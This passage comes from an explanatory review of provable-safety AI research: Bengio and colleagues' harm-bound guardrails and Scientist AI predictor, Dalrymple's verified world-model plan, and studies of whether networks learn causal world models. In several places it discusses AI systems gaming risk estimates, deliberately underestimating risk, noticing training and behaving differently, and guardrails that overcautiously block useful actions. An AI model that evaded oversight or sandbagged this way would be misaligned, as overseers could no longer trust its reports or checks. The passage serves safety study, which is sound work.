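The weighted average is 4.7%, so a guardrail that used the average and had a 10% limit would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the real risk is 30%. Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest prediction among the theories that are still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.05, theory C passes, because it has 9 of the top 99 percentage points, but theory D fails, with 1 of 100.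 The guardrail would then use 30% as its risk estimate and block the action. If α is 0.005, theory D also passes and the estimate rises to 90%.

Suppose the true theory is on the list with a prior weight of p, and α is less than δ × p. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate will then never fall below the true risk, however long the system runs and whatever actions it considers. The proof uses the same kind of quantity as the tank certificate. When the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its weight does not rise on average, so the chance of its weight ever falling below δ × p is at most δ. While the weight stays above that level it is also above α, so the true theory counts as plausible and the highest prediction can't be lower than the true theory's.

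A second bound applies when observations are independent draws from the same source. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm will predict a risk at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Independence is also unrealistic for an AI system whose actions affect what it observes next, so the first bound matters more.

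The first bound becomes harder to use as the model becomes broader. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ set to 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. If the prior instead favours simple theories by halving the weight for every extra bit of description, a theory that takes 100 bits, or about 12 characters of ordinary text, starts with a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be smaller still. The guardrail would then have to account for almost every theory that the data had not ruled out. More data can rule out more theories, but only if they make different predictions about what the system observes.

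A theory about when harm happens and a theory about when sensors record harm make the same predictions while the sensors work. If an AI system tampers with the sensors, the data will start to favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the rule will very probably keep both theories on the list until the tampering starts. The guardrail could therefore block the first act of tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

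### Testing the bound on an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are on or off, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. A lever's average reward is the number of its "on" features that are on the list, and each pull adds random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent seeks rewards, so it tends to prefer the levers most likely to cause an explosion. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory.

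The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each setting. A guardrail that knew the true theory almost eliminated explosions when it allowed only a very small risk per pull. With a limit of 10% per pull, explosions were common even though its estimates were perfect, because a limit on single actions can still permit a very high total risk. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%.

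The cautious rule prevented most explosions when α was close to 0, but it blocked almost every pull, so the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the weighted average. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001.

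In a separate test, the rule overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But for actions whose true risk was 50%, a large α usually gave too low an estimate. The overestimates came from less dangerous actions, where they were least needed. The game was also an easy setting for the method, because the true theory was always on the list and a computer could consider every alternative. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution and the amount of computation needed for the weights among their open problems. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

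### Keeping the predictor from acquiring goals

The harm bound depends on the guardrail reporting its estimates honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider whether training could produce a predictor that has its own goals and might deliberately underestimate a risk.

LawZero's researchers think that imitation is one way for a system to acquire goals. Language models learn to continue human text, which is full of people pursuing goals. *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes AI systems more likely to reproduce it. Scientist AI would therefore train only on "contextualised" data, in which each record is labelled as either a fact or a communication act. Facts include direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations. Most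 other text is recast as a communication act, such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The system learns that somebody made the claim and has to estimate separately whether it is true.

Users would ask the Predictor for the probability of one statement given others. It can answer directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might account for the evidence. The Predictor then gives each proposed statement a probability and averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. People can read these statements, so the reasoning is partly explicit even though the Predictor is a neural network.

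Dalrymple plans to adapt existing frontier models, whereas the Predictor wouldn't start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for contextualisation but don't provide an algorithm for it, so somebody still has to build software that can label a vast body of text correctly.

A system can also acquire goals through feedback from the real world. Suppose developers reward a predictor when its published forecasts prove accurate. A forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure, so training could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Scientist AI is meant to prevent this with "consequence-invariant" training, which uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Researchers can add records of a forecast's effects to the dataset for a new training run, but they can't use those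 records to choose between versions of the current Predictor.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance does not rule out all steering. In one of the paper's examples, forecasts push a number up or down, and the number line is symmetrical around zero. A fully consequence-invariant Predictor could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way. It could still steer the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

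After training, separate code screens each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. The estimate is the weighted average over theories (4.7% in the example above) rather than the figure from the most cautious plausible theory (30%), and the rule relies on a conservative threshold to allow for error. Because the rule compares odds, an increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as about tenfold, while one from 10% to 20% counts as only 2.25-fold. Designers could reduce the weight given to tiny increases by setting a floor under very small probabilities, which the paper allows. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, so it has the same weakness as the do-nothing baseline.

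### What the safety theorem proves

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount despite the guardrail. It groups all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the true posterior, and concludes that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

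R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a million.

As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, this is simple algebra once C exists. The theorem is only reassuring if C × R is small, which they argue informally. C should be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all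 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't require independence, and the paper offers this number only as an illustration. Real errors would probably not be independent, since a network that misjudges one kind of manipulative message is likely to misjudge thousands of similar ones. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be enormously larger. R is also very hard to measure, because only accurate Predictors matter and a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

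The theorem also measures danger using the posterior, not the real world. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, an honest Predictor will underestimate the risk of releasing it. The theorem gives no protection against this kind of model error, because such a Predictor doesn't count as dangerous under it. The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built around the Predictor, and designers would have to check the total risk from many releases separately.

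LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of training the Predictor, if the assumptions hold, but the whole system does involve a trade-off. The slot machine experiment showed that a guardrail becomes less useful as it withholds more answers.

LawZero's published work to late 2026 is mostly theory, but it has also run experiments on existing language models, described on its research page. Researchers took models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and altered their internal activity while they processed a particular sentence. They either masked some of the activity, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise. The models could easily identify the altered sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given labelled examples, they could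 also learn to distinguish masking from noise. This raises the possibility that a model could notice when it is being trained and behave differently, which would make its test results less trustworthy. The finding supports LawZero's reasons for wanting a different kind of AI system, but doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. LawZero plans to use them to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

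## What must be true for these agendas to succeed?

The Open Agency Architecture rests on four hypotheses, which Dalrymple set out in his 2022 post under the name davidad. The first is that people can understand a world model that covers enough of the world. The second is that keeping a describable set of harms near zero is enough for safety. The third is that software can verify capable policies soon enough to matter. The fourth is that training can produce AI systems that work to a deadline without locking in their effects. The plan also depends on two partly implicit premises. The resulting system must be useful enough to compete with other AI, and the companies and governments that could refuse it must adopt it.

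The other agendas don't need all of these premises. Safeguarded AI needs the technical premises only for one application at a time. Scientist AI doesn't require people to understand the whole model, though somebody still has to specify what counts as harm. Ruthenis's standalone world model has no policy to verify, so its success depends almost entirely on people being able to read the model.

### A model that covers enough of the world

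According to the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, a group of people could understand the finished model as well as they understand existing science. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, adds that the model must need little enough compute to run that developers can train a policy on it. It also reports that Dalrymple expected the modelling project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

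The model could leave some science out. If the AI system might disturb a physics experiment, the verifier can require it to stay away, and nobody has to model the physics. Kolly and Segerie therefore think the model could start at quantum chemistry, which describes how electrons hold atoms together, and work upwards. A commenter with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry replied that even this is nowhere near possible. Chemists can't reliably calculate whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide, a billion-billionth of a cubic millimetre, can take days on hundreds of processor cores.

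Another participant suggested that a specialised AI system could learn to predict chemistry, as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. That might make the computation feasible, but the guarantee would then depend on a predictor that people can't understand.

A better reply is that the model only has to predict what the safety specification mentions. In a 2024 forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one participant pointed out that engineers can prove a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the Earth's climate. Cryptographers can likewise prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. A sceptic answered that the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else in the world. How much this objection matters depends on the specification. A proof that an AI system never sends data outside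 a trusted channel may need only a model of some computers and cables, while a proof that it never causes a death would need a model of far more. The 2022 plan needed guarantees closer to the latter.

Dalrymple expects the model mostly to combine science that people already understand, with superhuman ingenuity needed for the engineering that an AI system does inside the model. He accepts that a very capable system might deduce that an accepted theory is wrong somewhere and exploit the error, but he suspects there are few such errors.

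### The robot factory and the unknown software flaw

A sceptical commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked how anyone would prove that a robot factory designed by a superhuman AI system was safe. The commenter thought AI would have to manage at least this much to be useful, and found it implausible that the plan could deliver it. The commenter also asked about household robots, and about AI-designed software and manufactured objects for people to use. In each case, much of the possible harm happens after the product leaves the place where somebody checked it.

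Dalrymple's own, more modest example in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* is of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. He thinks people could probably specify this well enough for the robots to act, but he accepts that such a task may not end the danger from other AI systems.

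A commenter called Fabien considered an even smaller guarantee, that a computer's screen reliably shows which program is running. An AI system could interfere with the screen using a zero-day, a software flaw that the developers don't know about. Fabien asked whether the world model would have to know every zero-day in advance, or whether engineers would have to verify all the computer's software and hardware, and at what cost. He added that computers are the easy case. He couldn't see how anyone would begin to prove that a sentence won't persuade people of something in a way they would have objected to beforehand.

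Another participant replied that the model doesn't need to find the flaws, because it can reject any action it can't clear. They said training would then favour simple actions that are easy to clear. Fabien agreed that bounding the risk of one action seems easier than proving that a whole system has no flaws, but he still doubted that anyone would soon do it for an AI system that does useful work.

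The conservative model prevents harm, but it may also block harmless actions. Suppose that one program in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw, the risk limit is one in 10,000, and the model can't distinguish safe programs from dangerous ones. It then assigns every program ten times the permitted risk, so the gatekeeper rejects all 1,000, including the 999 harmless ones. The model has to recognise at least some harmless programs before anyone can run any, and the sceptic in the 2024 discussion thought this would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. That seems too pessimistic for short programs written to be easy to verify, but programmers can already check those with existing tools. As the sceptic argued, the world model is only worth building if it can clear actions that existing tools can't.

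The reply in that discussion was that a detailed model of the human body might show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow. Drug designers could then use this bounded model to check the output of an AI system that knows a great deal the model leaves out. Nobody has a model that is detailed enough yet. Dalrymple thinks the most likely way for his plan to fail is that the AI system does nothing.

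### A list of harms that is long enough

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which concerns the specification, is that people can name some features of the future, each measuring a kind of damage, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes humanity's survival very likely. *A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposes specifying only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. This is much easier than writing down everything people value.

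Dalrymple compares writing a safety specification to protecting someone's hearing. You don't have to understand music to know that ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. He hopes that many harms can be described just as simply, as violations of a boundary such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. Violence and pandemics cross that boundary, whereas cancer develops inside it. The specification would therefore tell an AI system to prevent violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, because treating cancer would require crossing the boundary.

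The decibel limit works because music damages hearing mainly through loudness. An AI system with a difficult goal may have many ways to cause damage, and a list of features has to cover all of them. Forum member Joe Collman doubted that a list would do so, arguing that most futures that avoid a specified catastrophe might still be highly undesirable.

Manipulation is particularly hard to rule out. Dalrymple proposes that very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have already agreed on. Collman objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, for instance by strategically leaving information out. Wei Dai, another forum member, asked how a specification could define "not interfering" with people. Everything an AI system does has small effects that spread unpredictably, so the specification has to permit those effects while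 forbidding propaganda. The solar-panel robots mostly avoid this difficulty because they hardly talk to anyone, but an AI system that advises a government couldn't avoid it that way.

Dalrymple was optimistic about finding a list that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody thought of something better. But the 2022 plan allowed a policy to run for decades, and Kolly and Segerie raise the problem that such a list may not keep people safe for that long.

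### Proofs and deadlines

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that developers could train policies whose behaviour a trusted algorithm can verify. As in the gatekeeper workflow, AI systems would help search for the proof. Kolly and Segerie point to rapid progress in verification, from networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. However, the number of neurons is a poor guide to how complex an environment the methods can handle. Kolly and Segerie also note that comparable methods for systems trained by trial and error worked only in simple environments.

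The sceptic in the 2024 discussion doubted that anyone could prove much about a model that takes too much compute even to run on many inputs. Dalrymple, commenting as davidad, partly agrees. He doesn't expect existing methods to scale well and says the search for proofs will need powerful AI. He thinks an algorithm can find a valid upper limit on the risk in finite time, but the limit may be too loose to be useful. If the true risk is one in a million and the best provable limit is one in 50, the gatekeeper will still reject the policy.

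Dalrymple was most confident about the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis. Developers would design the reward so that it turns negative if the system runs past a set time. Suppose an agent earns one point for each finished task and loses ten for every minute it runs past Friday at noon. Its best policy is to finish what it can by noon and then stop. Kolly and Segerie describe a high-level policy that runs for perhaps a week and assigns tasks to narrow agents that each run for perhaps a minute. People would decide whether to start the high-level policy again.

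Collman asked whether the deadline also removes any guarantee about what happens afterwards. An agent that manages a reservoir for a week could keep every home supplied during that week and leave the reservoir empty. Designers could require the reservoir to end the week as full as it began, but they would have to think of that requirement and every other condition that matters later. A deadline therefore limits how long an agent pursues its goal but doesn't make the harms any easier to list.

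### Usefulness and adoption

Kolly and Segerie expect the plan to require the leading developers to stop building larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needed a great deal of computing. AI systems nearly as capable as humans would also have to write the world model. Kolly and Segerie think systems this capable could already speed up AI research, so the people building the world model might have little time before someone else used similar systems to make something more dangerous.

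Others may also find the finished system too restricted. One commenter doubted that enough people would voluntarily adopt a version that aims for only 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. If too few did, the plan would require worldwide enforcement to stop developers from relaxing the constraints.

Dalrymple's case for adoption is that a coalition can offer companies and governments a better deal than a race, because they would help choose the goals and could expect a share of the benefits. He admits that this works only if they believe that even the winner of a race might face a catastrophe. The coalition would also have to decide which stakeholders to count, such as countries, religions and people not yet born, and how much weight to give each. The 2023 roadmap called for commitments from the leading AI companies no later than 2028 and an international consortium by 2029. About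 two years after publishing the explanation, one of its authors wrote that international coordination was an even bigger bottleneck than expected.

A narrow programme is easier to adopt at the start. For example, an electricity company can use a verified grid controller without an agreement between rival AI companies.

### How the premises combine

A plan that depends on several premises can be unlikely to succeed even if each premise is likely to be true. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their individual probabilities. The percentages in this table are illustrations, not estimates for any real premise.

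| Chance of each premise | All four hold | All six hold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 41% | 26% |
| 90% | 66% | 53% |

The real premises are probably not independent. Very good AI modelling tools, for example, would help with the world model, the specification and the proofs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such tools arrive, and that each of the four technical premises has a 90% chance of being true if they do and a 30% chance if they don't. Each premise then has a 60% chance overall. But the chance that all four are true is 33%, rather than the 13% it would be if they were independent, because they tend to be true or false together.

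One premise can make another less likely. A more detailed world model is more likely to be sufficient, but it is harder to prove things about. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a sufficient model exists, and that verification has a 40% chance of working if the model is detailed enough to be sufficient and a 90% chance if it isn't. Each premise has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that both hold is 24%, compared with 36% if they were independent.

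Multiplying also gives too low a figure if part of the plan could succeed without the rest. In the later review, a co-author of the 2023 explanation suggests the plan might "decay gracefully" into building AI by ordinary software engineering, with readable code but no formal proofs. That would not deliver the guarantee, but it could still be useful.

Published estimates are low, even from people who like the plan. In a comment, davidad put the chance that it would work in time at about 30%. He wrote this while he still called the plan the Open Agency Architecture, a name he had dropped by March 2024. If the plan depends on six independent and equally likely premises, each would need to be about 82% likely to produce that figure. Since then, davidad has left ARIA, and the January 2026 posts listed on his profile page include one on aligning language models, so 30% may not be his current view.

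In 2023 a supporter who had spent more than 20 hours discussing the ideas with Dalrymple had 10–20% hope that the plan would become a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years. This is a lower bar than Dalrymple's, because a plan can be credible without working. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that the technical hopes would work out, but thought people rarely had both such hopes and a plan that might be feasible if those hopes worked out. In the later review, someone who co-wrote the explanation said the plan would probably not happen in time. None of these people published a calculation, so the numbers are best read as judgements.

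### Would anyone notice a false premise?

Dalrymple claimed in 2022 that if any of his hypotheses failed, people could detect the failure before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". If he is right, backing the plan risks mainly time and money.

The claim is convincing for several premises. If nobody can verify a capable policy, the gatekeeper has no certificate and doesn't let the system act. If the model is too conservative, developers will see it reject every useful action. If companies refuse to adopt the system, that will also be obvious. Another company's AI could still cause a catastrophe in the meantime, but this plan would not have caused it.

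A gap in the list of harms is harder to notice. The plan includes AI services that look for futures in which the system meets the specification but people would still be horrified. Each one they find reveals a harm missing from the list. As with ordinary testing, though, finding no more examples doesn't show that none remain.

The claim is weakest for errors in the world model. The storage tank's certificate was valid, but it gave the engineers no warning about rain. Credal sets help when modellers know what they are unsure about but, as Kolly and Segerie acknowledge, not with things nobody has thought of.

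The plan includes a search for such errors. Some of the AI services that write the model would look for events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. If the model allows water to flow uphill, a reviewer will notice and correct it. It is more dangerous for the model to rule out something that can really happen. A search through what the model allows can't produce that event, so it can reveal the error only if the same mistake also makes the model allow something strange.

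Training can make such errors matter more. Suppose developers consider 1,000 plans, and ten of them take a shortcut that the model wrongly treats as harmless. A plan picked at random would have a 1% chance of taking the shortcut. But if the shortcut saves money and training favours cheap plans, training will probably select one of the ten. One commenter on the 2022 post worried that the process that searches for the policy also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem.

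Part of Dalrymple's answer is that the policy would have no information about the world beyond what the human-approved model contains. It could then exploit an error in the model by accident but couldn't recognize it as an error. This is an advantage of the 2022 design, but it doesn't prevent the search from selecting the ten cheap plans, because selecting them doesn't require any information that the model is wrong. The later gatekeeper workflow loses some of this advantage because its controller starts as a frontier model that has already learned about the real world from its training data.

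Human review, the other safeguard, depends on enough people understanding the model. A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* warned that if only about ten people in the world know the theory of causality behind the model, they may notice a mistake too late. Kolly and Segerie have a similar worry about infra-Bayesianism, the theory the 2022 plan uses to reason about credal sets. They report a claim that only three people fully understood the main series of articles on it.

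Small prototypes could expose some of these failures early. The sceptic who asked about the robot factory wanted researchers to build prototypes first, and expected them to fail. The 2023 roadmap included a toy version of the video game *Super Mario*, with credal sets in its world model. About two years later, the plan's reviewer found that nobody had publicly built it, and called the lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending more plans of this kind to policymakers. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, couldn't work out what the *Super Mario* project was supposed to be.

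## Can a learner recover the right structure from data?

Most of these agendas expect machines to learn much of the world model, so they fail if machines learn the wrong causes. As in the barometer example, more records of the same kind may not correct this mistake, however intelligent the learner is.

### What observations leave open

A causal structure is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the available data and assumptions. Suppose a factory records pump speed, pipe pressure and floor vibration. All three are correlated, but speed and vibration are unrelated among occasions when the pressure is the same. Three simple structures fit this pattern, and they differ in what happens when someone sets the pressure by hand.

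| Structure | Does speed change? | Does vibration change? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed causes pressure, which causes vibration | No | Yes |
| Vibration causes pressure, which causes speed | Yes | No |
| Pressure causes both speed and vibration | Yes | Yes |

The records do rule out some structures. For example, if speed and vibration were separate causes of pressure, they would normally be unrelated across all occasions. A single experiment on the pressure distinguishes the three structures in the table.

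That is only enough if the factory has recorded every common cause. Suppose the operator on duty influences both speed and pressure, and pressure causes vibration. This structure also fits the records, and setting the pressure has the same effects as in the table's first row. Someone would also have to set the speed to find out whether speed affects pressure.

Assumptions can sometimes replace experiments. If the pump's speed always changes before the pressure does, the pressure can't be the cause. If an effect is a curved function of its cause plus independent random noise, the same kind of equation usually won't fit with cause and effect swapped, so a learner can work out the direction from records alone. But this depends on the assumption about noise being correct.

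Changes that nobody planned as experiments can help too. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a learner that knows how two variables are related in one setting and sees only one of them in another. Suppose a doctor has records of a disease and a symptom, and moves to a ward where a treatment has made the disease rarer. If the disease causes the symptom, the symptom should also be rarer, which the doctor can check without diagnosing the new patients. If the symptom causes the disease, the symptom should be as common as before. To tell which is true, the doctor has to know that the treatment acts on the disease and not directly on the symptom.

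### Why capable agents need some of the structure

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. They measure adaptation by regret, which is how far an agent's average score falls short of the best possible one. The changes are known interventions on the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable at some value, and mixtures in which each intervention happens with some probability.

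For almost all environments that meet the conditions, the choices of an agent with zero regret under every such change determine the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. If the agent has a little regret, its choices determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small.

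The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's prediction switches. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a machine will fail. An experimenter tells it that someone will overheat the machine with probability q and will otherwise prevent it from failing. The agent should predict failure only if q times the chance that an overheated machine fails exceeds one half. If its prediction switches at q = 0.625, that chance must be 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 80%. The experimenter can recover the rest of the model by using other mixtures of interventions.

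The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the variables that determine the score, such as predictions and many diagnoses. It doesn't cover a controller that opens valves, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data aren't enough to identify the causal structure, the agent can't learn it, and so can't adapt as well as the theorem assumes.

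Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has a finite number of states, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals. The agent's success rate on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. An algorithm can then use the agent's choices to estimate P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

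√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The algorithm gives the agent a choice between two goals. For example, one goal might be to make an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other to make it succeed more than 30 times. A competent agent's choice shows which outcome it considers more likely, and varying the threshold narrows down the probability that the action succeeds.

For a perfect agent (δ = 0), the formula limits the error on a 50% probability to 10 percentage points if the agent can handle 51 subgoals, and to one point if it can handle 5,001. The result does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices carry no information about these probabilities.

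They also tested a simplified algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 fully visible states is much simpler than a power grid.

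### What an extracted model could leave out

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help plans like Dalrymple's. If an AI system learns to act in the world before people can model it, people could extract a model from the system. The more capable the system, the more accurate the extracted model would be.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which often matter most for safety. Suppose an action causes an explosion one time in 10,000. For a perfect agent that handles sequences of 51 subgoals, the formula allows an error of 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the true probability. The agent would have to handle sequences of about 20,000 subgoals to bring the allowed error down to the true probability. The actual error might be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon,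 may not need to learn about some unlikely transitions.

The 2024 result recovers only variables that affect the agent's score, so it can miss other dangers. If a plant controller's score depends only on output, the recovered model may leave out whether fumes reach a nearby school. The 2025 result covers every visible state, but it doesn't show which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

An extracted model may also be unreadable. The 2025 algorithm produces a table of probabilities for moving between states. With 20 states and five actions, the table has 2,000 entries. A system with 100 on-off components has about 10³⁰ states, so nobody could store its table, let alone read it. Someone would still have to find a compact description with meaningful parts. The method also assumes that the agent is competent at the goals it receives, so the extracted model could be wrong if the agent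 deliberately chose badly.

### When no candidate is true

A learner can also fail because the true system isn't among the models it considers. Bengio and colleagues' first harm bound, for example, requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If it isn't, more data will usually make the learner more confident in whichever wrong theory fits the data best overall, even if that theory is badly wrong about harm.

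Suppose a tank leaks on one step in 1,000, and on the other steps its level is equally likely to rise or fall. A learner considers only two theories.

| | Chance of a rise when there is no leak | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| True system | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Theory A | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Theory B | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |

After 1,000 steps, the learner will typically have seen one leak and about 500 rises. Theory B is right about leaks, but it predicted about 400 rises and so fits the common events poorly. If the theories started with equal weight, the data favour theory A by roughly two million to one, even though theory A underestimates the risk of a leak by a factor of 1,000.

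The learner could notice that something is wrong by checking how well each theory predicts the data, as well as which predicts them better. Under theory A, the chance of even one leak in 1,000 steps is only about 0.1%. Under theory B, 500 rises would be extremely unlikely. Both theories predict the data poorly, which suggests that the list is incomplete, but somebody still has to think of a better theory. This check also works only after a leak has happened, so if the first leak would be a disaster, the learner has to find the error some other way.

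A credal set can have the same problem, because even a set of infinitely many theories may exclude the true one.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

These theorems set out what is possible in principle, but experiments on small, known worlds can show what networks actually learn. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They generated routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points and wrote each as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction.

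A network can pass this test without learning much about its world. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore added two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether it recognises continuations that are possible in one situation but not in another. They also forced the networks to take detours.

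| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million shortest routes | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 million shortest routes with simulated traffic | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| 91 million random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When there were no detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of origin and destination that weren't in its training data. That data contained only efficient journeys, so it held little information about what happens after a wrong turn. Random walks cover more of the map and work more like experiments, but the network trained on them still produced valid routes only 74% of the time when random detours replaced three-quarters of its choices, and 51% when the detours were the legal turns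 it rated least likely.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations, and some streets would have needed flyovers. When they instead used routes from the real map, with random errors added at the same rate, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

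Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by looking inside the same network. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also make the network navigate from a new position by changing its internal record of the taxi's position. When they inserted an intersection and a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets.

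They traced the errors to how the network tracks the taxi's position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the true position becomes weak enough for the network to confuse that position with another. In 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network failed the compression test even though it had located the taxi correctly after both. Strengthening the position signal or removing the interference prevented many illegal turns.

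This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer an incoherent map from the random-walk network's errors. But the network still made an illegal turn on about a quarter of rides in Beckmann and colleagues' own run of the hardest detour test, so an auditor who found the accurate map inside it could still be wrong about what it would do. Beckmann and colleagues also used their knowledge of Manhattan's map to find the network's version, and people who need a machine to discover an unknown structure don't have that knowledge.

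A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the planets' positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on unseen systems.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions, and got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas didn't include distance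 at all. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified some causes of this failure. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network given the last 100 positions then learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. When they gave it only the last two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly.

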